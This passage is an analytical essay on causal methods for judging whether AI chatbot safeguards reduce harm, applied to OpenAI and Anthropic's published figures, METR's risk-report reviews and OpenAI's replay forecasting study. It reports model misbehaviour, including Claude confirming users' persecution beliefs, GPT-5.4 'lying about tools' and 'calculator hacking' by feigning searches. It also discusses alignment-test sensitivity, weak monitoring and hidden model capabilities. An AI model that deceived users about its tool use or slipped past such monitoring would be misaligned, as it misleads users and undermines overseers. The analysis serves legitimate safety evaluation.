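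Adding more waiting regions is of limited help. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026) shows that each estimate is wrong by the difference between the change the treated region would have had without the treatment and the change in the comparison region. The treated region's unknown change affects every estimate equally, so comparing the estimates can't reveal it. For example, if a new crisis helpline would have lowered the treated region's rate to 9 even without the safeguard, and the rates in ten waiting regions all fell from 12 to 10.5, all ten comparisons would show the same false effect of 1.5.

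The parallel trends assumption is especially doubtful when a company launches first in a region that has just had a bad month, since part of that month was probably bad luck. The analyst could instead compare the region with regions still waiting for the safeguard that had an equally bad month. It is worth trying both methods. García Meixide and Ríos Insua describe Ding and Li's result that, under certain conditions, the true effect lies between the two estimates as long as either method's assumption holds.

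If companionship and work conversations follow different trends, the analyst also needs to adjust for the traffic mix, but the safeguard may have changed that mix. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) handles this by giving the mix two possible values as well, one with the treatment and one without. For the region with the safeguard, the log shows only the mix with the treatment, so the analyst has to estimate the mix without it.

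If the safeguard applies only to companionship conversations, work conversations offer another comparison. Suppose harm in companionship conversations falls by 3 per 10,000 more in the region with the safeguard than in the waiting region, and harm in work conversations falls by 0.5 per 10,000 more. The safeguard can't have directly caused the difference in work conversations, so a triple difference subtracts it and leaves an effect of 2.5 per 10,000. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) develops such a design and notes that the treatment must not affect the extra comparison group. The design also requires other regional events to change harm in both kinds of conversation by the same amount, which is hard to believe when one kind is eight times as risky.

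### Building a comparison region

Sometimes no single region still waiting for the safeguard resembles the one that has it. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several waiting regions, with weights chosen so that the average matches the treated region before the launch. In this example, equal weights give an exact match.

| | Two months before | One month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
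| Region with the safeguard | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| Waiting region A | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Waiting region B | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| Average of A and B | 14 | 12 | 10.5 |

The estimated effect is again 1.5 per 10,000. Difference-in-differences, with the month before the launch as the baseline, would have given 2 per 10,000 with region A alone and 1 per 10,000 with region B alone.

A synthetic control works only if the weighted average would have kept matching the treated region without the safeguard. García Meixide and Ríos Insua stress that a good match beforehand doesn't prove this. They also require that the treatment not affect the comparison units. This may fail on a chat service if people in one region publish ways around the filter and people elsewhere copy them.

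After a full launch, no regions are still waiting for the safeguard, so the company needs another comparison group. It may have another product that received the new model without the safeguard, such as a service for businesses. But business users have few companionship conversations, so this comparison would be more convincing for work conversations.

### Launches in waves

A company that launches a safeguard region by region creates useful comparisons even if it never planned an experiment, because each region is a control until its own launch date. If harm falls after the launch in one region after another, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. But if the company starts where harm is rising fastest, the regions' trends aren't parallel. Choosing the order at random would avoid this.

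Analysts usually fit such data with a regression that has a term for each region, one for each month and one for whether the safeguard was on. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong if the safeguard's effect changes over time. Suppose harm in two regions would have stayed at 12 per 10,000 without the safeguard, and the safeguard prevents 1 harm per 10,000 in its first month and 4 in its second.

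| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 12 | 11 (safeguard on) | 8 (safeguard on) |
| Late region | 12 | 12 | 11 (safeguard on) |

In this case, the regression estimate is the average of two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, harm falls by 1 per 10,000 in the early region and stays the same in the late region, which correctly gives a reduction of 1. Between months 2 and 3, harm falls by 1 in the late region, where the safeguard has just launched, and by 3 in the early region, where it is becoming more effective. Using the early region as the control therefore gives a false increase of 2. The regression estimate is an increase of 0.5 per 10,000, even though the safeguard reduced harm in every region and month it was on, by an average of 2.

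*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) calls using an already treated region as a control a "forbidden comparison". *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) warns that the regression can give a positive estimate even when every true effect is negative, because it gives some effects a negative weight. Here, the early region's effect in month 3 has a weight of −0.5. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that when a launch happens in waves, negative weights are most likely for groups that started early.

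The problem disappears if the effect stays constant over time, even if it differs between regions. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) describes constancy over time as often implausible. It is particularly implausible for a safeguard that users learn to evade and engineers keep adjusting.

Newer methods avoid forbidden comparisons. One compares each region only with regions that haven't launched yet, then averages the results using weights that are never negative. Another estimates the region and month terms from untreated months alone, then uses them to predict the rates that treated regions would have had without the safeguard. Neither can estimate the effects in month 3 of the example, because every region has the safeguard by then. If the example had a third region that went without the safeguard and stayed at 12, both methods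 would recover the true average of 2.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to test how much this matters in practice. The agents replicated 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers and repeated them with newer methods. The estimate changed sign in 12.0 to 14.9 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method, but some of these changes were due to noise. Hull estimates that the older regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign only 0.7 to 2.4 per cent of the time.

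Business research, which covers platform and feature launches, has a worse record. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) repeated the exercise, and the sign of the estimated effect changed in 18.0 to 25.1 per cent of comparisons. These comparisons came from only about 30 papers, so a single paper can noticeably change the results. Disagreement was concentrated in a few papers, in data where units entered or left partway through, and in studies where every unit eventually received the treatment. A safeguard launched in waves usually reaches everyone eventually, so the newer methods are the safer choice despite their larger margins of error.

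### When the regions differ in ways nobody recorded

Parallel trends can also fail because the effect of a hidden factor grows over time. Suppose the invented company tests its safeguard on some users in one region for a month and then gives it to everyone there, while another region waits. Users who intend harm account for 20 per cent of conversations in the test region and 10 per cent in the waiting region. Without the safeguard, a news story between the two months would raise these users' harm rate from 40 to 60 per 10,000, while everyone else's would stay at 5. The overall rate would then rise from 12 to 16 in the test region but only from 8.5 to 10.5 in the waiting region.

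Difference-in-differences adds the waiting region's rise of 2 to the test region's earlier rate of 12 and predicts a rate of 14 without the safeguard. If the test region's recorded rate with the safeguard is also 14, the estimated effect is zero, even though the safeguard prevented 2 harms per 10,000.

*Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (Park, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for this kind of error. The correction uses two proxies, which are recorded variables related to the hidden factor. It is designed mainly for drug trials that offer everyone the drug after an initial randomised period, but the paper also discusses tests on online platforms.

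In the example, one proxy could be heavy use of an unrelated feature before the test, which applies to 70 per cent of conversations by users who intend harm and 10 per cent of the rest. The other could be a slow connection, because people who intend harm may use anonymising networks. Suppose half of the waiting region's conversations are on slow connections. Users who intend harm account for 16 per cent of these and 4 per cent of those on fast connections. The company can't see these shares, but it can see what follows from them:

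| Waiting region | Rise in harm rate | Heavy users of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connections | 3.2 | 19.6% |
| Fast connections | 0.8 | 12.4% |

The company then looks for two numbers, a for heavy users of the feature and b for everyone else, that reproduce both rises:

0.196a + 0.804b = 3.2

0.124a + 0.876b = 0.8

The solution is a = 30 and b = −3.33. Their weighted average gives the right overall change whatever the share of users who intend harm, although they aren't the actual changes in harm for the two groups. In the test region, heavy users of the feature account for 22 per cent of conversations, so the predicted rise is 0.22 × 30 − 0.78 × 3.33 = 4. The estimated rate without the safeguard is therefore 16, which is correct.

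The method of Park and colleagues depends on the following assumptions:

- Among people who are alike in every relevant recorded and hidden way, the gap between the two populations' untreated outcomes stays constant over time.
- These recorded and hidden factors account for any other link between a person's outcome and the population they belong to.
- Once these factors are held fixed, feature use is unrelated to region and connection speed, and connection speed is unrelated to the change in harm.
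- Every kind of person in the test population also occurs in the untreated outside population.
- The proxies vary enough with the hidden factor. If intent had three levels, for example, each proxy would need at least three categories.

Park and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data modelled on an Alzheimer's trial and a separate observational study. They used patients' initial cognitive scores as the hidden factor and estimated how well untreated patients would manage everyday tasks after a year. The method's bias was −0.005, compared with −0.54 to −0.90 for three rival methods. But its standard error was 0.48, so a single estimate could still be far off.

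They also built the data so that the proxy used for prediction was valid. In further simulations that broke some assumptions mildly or moderately, the method still outperformed the alternatives in nearly all cases. These results are good evidence that the method works when suitable proxies exist, but not that a chat service has any. For online tests, Park and colleagues suggest proxies such as past use of unrelated features and network delays. A company would have to argue that these are informative about intent, and that slow connections don't themselves change how harm develops.

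The method also needs a population that remains untreated after the test ends. If the company launches the safeguard in the waiting region too, it can no longer measure the rises of 3.2 and 0.8 that it uses to calculate a and b.

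## What do the labs' own before-and-after figures show?

OpenAI published safeguard figures in October 2025 without a comparison group, such as a region still waiting for the update. On 3 October, the company had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. At the end of the month, it estimated that responses fell short of its standards less often than with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The estimated reduction was 65 per cent both in conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms and in those about self-harm and suicide, and about 80 per cent in those involving emotional reliance on the model.

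Besides updating the model, OpenAI had widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It credits the fall for self-harm to the improved model and the additional safeguards together. It credits the falls for the other two topics to the model update alone, although the figures come from ordinary traffic, where users had the other measures as well. OpenAI's post doesn't give dates for the hotlines, rerouting or reminders. Any that were in place by 15 August can't explain the fall, but if any came later, this was a bundled launch and the percentages measure at most the effect of the whole package.

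The figures partly adjust for the traffic mix. Each is a share of responses in conversations on one topic, so it wouldn't fall merely because fewer people in crisis used ChatGPT. But the conversations within a topic may have changed, as they did under the invented service's "companionship" label, and so may the definition of the topic. OpenAI sorts conversations using taxonomies, its detailed guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad responses, and it keeps refining them. If 1,000 conversations meet a definition and 200 of them get a bad response, the rate is 20 per cent. If a broader definition then adds 1,000 milder conversations, 20 of which get a bad response, the rate falls to 11 per cent although no response has changed. Scoring the August and October conversations with the same taxonomy would prevent this, and OpenAI may well have done so, but it doesn't say.

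It doesn't give the underlying rates either. A fall of 65 per cent could be from 20 to 7 per cent of responses or from 1 to 0.35 per cent. What OpenAI does estimate is how often each topic comes up:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

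For suicide, the first column counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million users a week at the time, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. These estimates describe what users write, but a harm rate also depends on how ChatGPT answers. If 10 per cent of responses to messages with signs of psychosis or mania had been inadequate in August, a 65 per cent fall would have cut such responses from 10 to 3.5 per million messages. If 1 per cent had been inadequate, they would have fallen from 1 to 0.35 per million. The estimates also cover a single period, so they can't be used to tell whether the share of people in crisis changed between August and October.

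### The same prompts for two models

OpenAI made two further comparisons outside ordinary traffic. One was a set of automated tests in which the August and October models answered the same difficult prompts, more than 1,000 on each topic, and another model graded the answers. A new school year or a change of users can't affect the result, because the company chose both the prompts and the model. The share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27 to 92 per cent for severe symptoms, from 77 to 91 for self-harm and from 50 to 97 for emotional reliance.

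In the other comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to serious mental-health situations. Their baseline was GPT-4o, an older model, and OpenAI doesn't state whether both models answered identical prompts. The three sets of results, expressed as falls in undesired responses, differ a good deal:

| | Ordinary traffic (against August GPT-5) | Automated tests (against August GPT-5) | Clinicians' ratings (against GPT-4o) |
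|---|---|---|---|
| Severe symptoms | 65% | about 90% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | about 60% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | about 95% | 42% |

There is no reason to expect the automated test results to agree with the figures from real conversations, because the tests measure how the new model responds to a deliberately hard set of prompts, without hotlines, rerouting or break reminders. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety documentation, warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. To predict the effect on real conversations, an analyst would have to reweight the results by how often each kind of prompt occurs in practice, as in the transport formula.

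The choice of prompts may also exaggerate the new model's improvement. According to the addendum, OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 200 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the old model's 200 failures, the new model will fail about 40 times, an apparent improvement of 80 per cent. The same problem arises in Campbell's example of the record year for road deaths. OpenAI did rerun the August model on the two newest tests, which removes the bias due to luck in individual answers but not the bias due to the old model's persistent weak spots.

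Those two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, produced the largest gains, at 65 and 47 percentage points. Among the 11 older categories in the addendum, the largest gain was 12.5 points, and the score for extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent. The update targeted mental health and emotional reliance, so one would hope for large gains there, but OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to judge it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to meet the grader's criteria. Scores also rose for harassment and personal data, two older categories that have little to do with distress, so either the training had wider benefits or the October model update included other changes as well.

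Clinicians are less closely tied to the taxonomies, although members of the same network also wrote ideal responses for OpenAI. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 per cent of the responses. If two raters are each right with probability a, independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 74 per cent agreement implies that each is right about 85 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate would make a true fall from 40 to 20 per cent look like a fall from 43 to 29 per cent, a third instead of a half. The clinicians' figures could therefore understate the improvement over GPT-4o.

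Together, the tests make it very likely that the October model handles these topics better than its predecessors. They can't show how much of the 65 to 80 per cent fall seen in ordinary traffic is due to the model. Replaying real conversations with a new model, as OpenAI has also done, comes closer to answering that question.

### With and without a safety summary

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports tests that come closer to measuring a single safeguard. The safeguard is safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. Comparing logged conversations with and without summaries would not reliably show whether they work, because ChatGPT uses a summary only when someone has already given cause for concern. Conversations with summaries will therefore tend to be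 more dangerous than those without, even if the summaries help.

OpenAI compared responses in everyday chats with and without the summary, and found no meaningful user preference between them. The comparison is clean because OpenAI controlled whether the summary was supplied, but it measures a side effect of the safeguard rather than its effect on harm.

The harm results are harder to interpret because OpenAI reports the combined result of several updates. Besides adding the summaries, it had changed its policies and trained the model to pay more attention to context. In constructed scenarios spread over several conversations, safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 52 per cent for harm to others and 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm. Within single long conversations, the improvements were 16 and 50 per cent respectively. The summaries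 carry information from one conversation to another, so the gains within single conversations presumably come from the training. The gains across conversations could come from the summaries, the training or any mix of the two.

An improvement of 50 per cent is also ambiguous without a starting point. A rise in safe responses from 60 to 90 per cent cuts failures by three quarters, while a rise from 20 to 30 per cent cuts them by only an eighth. The October figures measure falls in bad responses and the May figures measure rises in good ones, so a reader can't compare them directly.

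### When the detector changes

All these figures depend on a person or an automated system correctly recognising bad responses. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detection system's sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag.

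Suppose 10 in every 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. It flags 8 of the harmful conversations and about 10 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or 18 in total. If engineers then raise the specificity to 99.95 per cent, the detector still flags 8 harmful conversations but only about 5 harmless ones. The measured harm rate falls by 28 per cent, from 18 to 13 per 10,000, although the true rate is still 10 per 10,000.

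Writing p for the true harm rate, q for the measured one, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity,

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the right specificity for each period, the formula turns both 18 and 13 back into 10. It can also reveal that a safeguard did more than the flags suggest. If the invented service's detector had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.95 per cent in both months, about 5 flags per 10,000 conversations were false alarms each time. The true harm rate then fell from 8.8 to 3.3 per 10,000, which is 62 per cent, while the flags fell by only 36 per cent. (The change in users would still account for part of either fall.)

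The correction depends on accurate error rates, and for rare events it is very sensitive to the specificity. If the company didn't notice that its new detector was more specific and used 99.9 per cent for both periods, it would calculate a fall from 10 to less than 4 per 10,000, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figures. The company would need human labels for about 380,000 harmless conversations to measure a specificity of 99.9 per cent to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Even then, the corrected harm rate would be uncertain by more than 1 per 10,000 in either direction.

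Reviewing only the flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers confirm 8 of every 18 flags, the company can divide 8 by the sensitivity of 80 per cent to get an estimate of 10 harmful conversations, without knowing the specificity. But to learn the sensitivity, it must find harmful conversations that the detector missed. There are only 2 of these in nearly 10,000 unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about half a million, chosen at random, to find 100.

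The formula sometimes gives a negative harm rate, which is impossible. With 9 flags per 10,000 and an assumed specificity of 99.9 per cent, the corrected rate is −1.25 per 10,000. Such a result means that the assumed specificity is too low or that chance produced unusually few false alarms, although analysts usually replace it with zero.

A safeguard can also change the detector's error rates. Users who learn to word requests so that a filter misses them may escape the detector too. If sensitivity drops from 80 to 60 per cent while harm stays the same, flags fall from 18 to 16, and a correction based on the old sensitivity gives a harm rate of 7.5 instead of 10. The formula also assumes that the reference standard is always right, which is doubtful because clinicians disagree. Even a perfect correction only converts flags into an estimate of harm, and leaves open the back-door paths through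 the traffic mix, user behaviour and the model version.

### A rise that Anthropic didn't attribute to its models

Applying one detector to old and new conversations avoids some of these errors. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and two academic groups, to look for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the model's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

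To study trends, they sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. This case involves a new model and a rise rather than a safeguard and a fall, but the problem is the same as for the invented service, because other things also changed at about the same time.

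Sharma and colleagues first considered the topics people discussed. The six topics with the highest rates all became more common, which would raise the overall rate even if Claude and its users behaved exactly as before. But the rate also rose within these topics. Because this comparison holds the topic fixed, as the back-door formula does, it shows that the shift in topics can't explain the whole increase.

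The adjustment is partial because it controls only for topic. Different people may have discussed their relationships in the later period, or the same people may have discussed them differently.

There were signs that one of these had happened. Markers of user vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major life crisis, became considerably more common. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have begun to give feedback. They think a third explanation, that users' lives had become harder, is unlikely.

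Adjusting for vulnerability would help if more vulnerable people arrived for reasons unrelated to the model. But if a more sympathetic model encouraged people to confide in it, disclosed vulnerability would be a mediator, like the traffic mix when a safeguard drives users away. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new releases may change who uses Claude, who gives feedback and how people behave, so both could be happening at once.

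For these reasons they do not attribute the increase to any particular model version. They also note that it built up over several months, whereas a release alone might have caused a sudden jump. That argument is weaker than it looks, since users may adopt a new model gradually and take time to trust it. They are still right not to attribute the increase to a particular version, because a gradual rise is compatible with the new models having a large effect, a small one or none.

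### Who presses the thumb

Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. But people choose whether to rate, and Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the sample probably over-represents both very good and very bad conversations. Anthropic also says the rate could rise because models improve. As a model makes fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback.

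Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a month. In 1,000 of them the model could disempower the user, and users rate 5 per cent of these. In another 10,000 the model fails at the task, and users rate 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The feedback contains 50 potentially disempowering conversations out of 1,940, or 2.6 per cent. If a new model reduces the number of failed tasks to 4,000 and nothing else changes, the feedback contains the same 50 out of 1,400, or 3.6 per cent. The share rises by nearly two fifths because the model fails at fewer tasks.

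In the causal graph, harm and task failure both affect whether someone leaves a rating, so leaving a rating is a collider, and a study of rated conversations conditions on it. There is some reason to think harm affects ratings, because conversations with disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. People who are pleased with a conversation may be more inclined to rate it, but the share of thumbs up among rated conversations can't establish that.

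Sharma and colleagues avoided this selection in a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A single week can't show a trend, but it can show roughly how common the problem was. Markers that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052). The interval allows for chance in the sampling but not for mistakes by the classifier. One additional false alarm in every 10,000 conversations would raise the estimate by 0.01 percentage points, more than the width of the interval.

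More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a generous test because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and a mild case rated as moderate passes while still counting towards the trend. Mild cases of potential belief distortion were about four times as common as moderate ones (roughly 1 in 60 conversations, compared with 1 in 245). If the classifier rated a tenth of the mild cases as moderate, it would inflate the moderate count by about 40 per cent. Sharma and colleagues also found a clear type of false alarm, in which the classifier flagged many users for treating Claude as their master when they had ordered Claude to treat them as its master.

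Using the same classifier throughout rules out a classifier upgrade as the cause of the rise. Its error rates could still have changed, because the language of both users and models changed during the year.

### Low risk, but for which reason?

People can disagree about what keeps a risk low even when the harm has never occurred. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The evaluation group METR then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because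 the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The two sides have no harm rate to compare here, so they have to reason about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. A simple version of this reasoning multiplies the probabilities that a model attempts something catastrophic, that it is capable of succeeding, and that the safeguards fail to stop it. The following figures are invented, and both sets give the same overall risk.

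| Main reason for the low risk | Model attempts it | Model is capable of it | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capabilities | 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Strong safeguards | 10% | 1 in 50 | 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 |

Now suppose the next model has a one in two chance of being capable. If the other probabilities stay the same, the risk becomes 1 in 40 in the first case and 1 in 4,000 in the second. Two people can therefore agree about the present risk but disagree by a factor of a hundred about the risk from the next model. The safeguards might also work less well against a stronger model, which would make both figures too low.

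Part of the disagreement is about sensitivity, as with the harm detectors. When METR (2026) earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests never raise false alarms. If they would detect such a model 95 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent. If they would detect it only half the time, the chance is still about 5 per cent. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld from its public report.

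Relying on limited capabilities is also uncomfortable because those capabilities are changing. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from models that speed up AI research, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold concerns research ability, not misalignment, so the finding doesn't directly undermine the October conclusion, but it suggests that an argument from limited capabilities may not hold for long.

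The October review assessed an argument and took no measurements. It relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it required no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review this brief can't establish why the risk was low.

Company records can be wrong about whether a safeguard was working. The same blog post reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. An analyst who recorded the safeguard as on throughout those months would have put unprotected conversations in the protected group. If the classifier works, that mistake would make it look less effective than it is.

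### OpenAI's planned safety report

OpenAI plans to publish figures more regularly in a Community Safety Report on violence prevention and the effectiveness of its safeguards (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI has promised relevant data and anonymised examples, but it hasn't listed the measures it will report or committed to publishing error rates for its age-prediction system.

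The first editions will be difficult to use because of their timing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that several safeguards were due to start rolling out within weeks of the announcement on 30 October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. It will also be able to end chats in which someone is fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the accounts of people whose chats ChatGPT repeatedly ends. The first edition will therefore cover about four months without these measures and at most two with them. The separate version for teenagers also launched during that half-year. A single six-month total would mix all these periods, and comparing it with the next edition's total would mean comparing autumn with spring.

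Some of the measures will change the figures without necessarily changing the amount of harm. Age prediction, for example, moves users between the adult and teenage groups. Suppose that 900 recorded adults have a harm rate of 5 per 10,000 conversations, 100 recorded teenagers have a rate of 20, and everyone uses the service equally. The system then correctly reclassifies 50 of the recorded adults, whose rate is 10, as teenagers. The adult rate falls to 4.7 and the teenage rate to 16.7, but the rate for all 1,000 users is still 6.5. A company that published only the two group rates could report an improvement in both.

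OpenAI has released only one figure so far, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter to compare it with, and did not say how many users or conversations were involved. Counts for several quarters would still be ambiguous, because referrals can rise when threats become more common, when detection improves or when staff lower the bar for contacting the police. OpenAI says that the referrals help to disrupt violent plots and links to news reports of two cases. In one, the Brazilian police arrested a man accused of planning to kill his son, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. Neither case is evidence of how often a threat would have come to nothing without a referral.

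## Can replaying old conversations separate the model from the traffic?

A chat company can give an old conversation a different treatment by having another model answer it, which a hospital can't do with a past patient. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. For each one, they kept the conversation prefix (everything up to and including that message) and discarded the rest. An unreleased OpenAI model then wrote the next reply, and another model with fixed grading instructions judged whether the reply was bad. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After the release, the company can check the forecast by having the same grader score the new model's real replies.

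In the invented service's graph, calendar time has arrows into both the model version and the traffic mix, so the two tend to change together. A replay removes the arrow into the model version, because the analyst decides which model answers. Writing C for the prefix, the rate of harmful replies from model m is

P(H | do(M=m)) = Σ_c P(H | do(M=m), C=c) · P(C=c)

This looks like the back-door formula with the prefix as the adjustment set, but the first factor comes from running the model, not from searching the log for conversations that used it. Positivity holds because the company can send any prefix to any model. Unrecorded intent can't confound the comparison, because both models answer the same message from the same person. If 20 per cent of the prefixes are about companionship, that share is the same for both models, even if the mix changes next month. However, H has a narrower meaning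 here than before, because it records whether the reply was harmful, not whether anyone came to harm.

### An idea from advertising

Williams and colleagues took this way of thinking from Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, they asked how the system would have performed if engineers had used a different scoring model while the data was coming in. Replay can answer this only if the analyst knows every function on the causal paths between what was changed and what is measured. Replay works for an image classifier, because anyone can run a new classifier on old labelled images and count its mistakes. It doesn't work for clicks on advertisements, because engineers wrote the code that chooses the advertisements but don't have a full description of how people decide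 whether to click.

Bottou and colleagues needed an experiment to estimate clicks. On each page view, they multiplied the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent position by a random number. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks and reweighted them to estimate what would have happened with other minimums. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages on which the minimum really was about 18 per cent lower.

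The same condition determines what a chat company can learn by replay. The company can replay the path from the model to a flagged reply because it can rerun both the reply and the grader. The path from the model to the user's next message, or to the user leaving or coming to harm, runs through the user, whose reactions the company can't rerun. Bottou and colleagues ask instead what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and they recommend tracking other measures, such as user satisfaction, that may reveal when people have reacted.

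### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four "Thinking" releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't share their data for model improvement. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tools. They registered these forecasts before the release and revised them after it, once they had improved the replay software but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

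One alternative to replay was a set of challenging prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 comparable cases where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54 per cent). Three of those cases concern extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no bad answers from either model and the tie counted as a miss. Replay's lead is smaller without those three cases (9 against 7 out of 10) and across all 27 comparable changes, large and small (20 against 16).

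The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly preserves their order will correlate strongly. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

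Williams and colleagues compared replay with the assumption that rates would not change and found no overall gain (p = 0.66). Before they corrected a transcription error that had favoured replay, p was 0.20. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay did better in 8 of those. This second count overstates replay's advantage, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did guarantees that the no-change forecast was poor.

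The individual results vary widely. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying old conversations correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which could not have been predicted from the old rates alone. The method failed badly on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall, but it rose to 21 times the forecast. Replay also missed the rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, a category OpenAI had worked on the previous autumn.

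None of this directly tests whether replay isolates a model's effect. A forecast for April can fail because April's users are different, even if the replay measured the model's effect on March's users perfectly.

### Traffic or replay?

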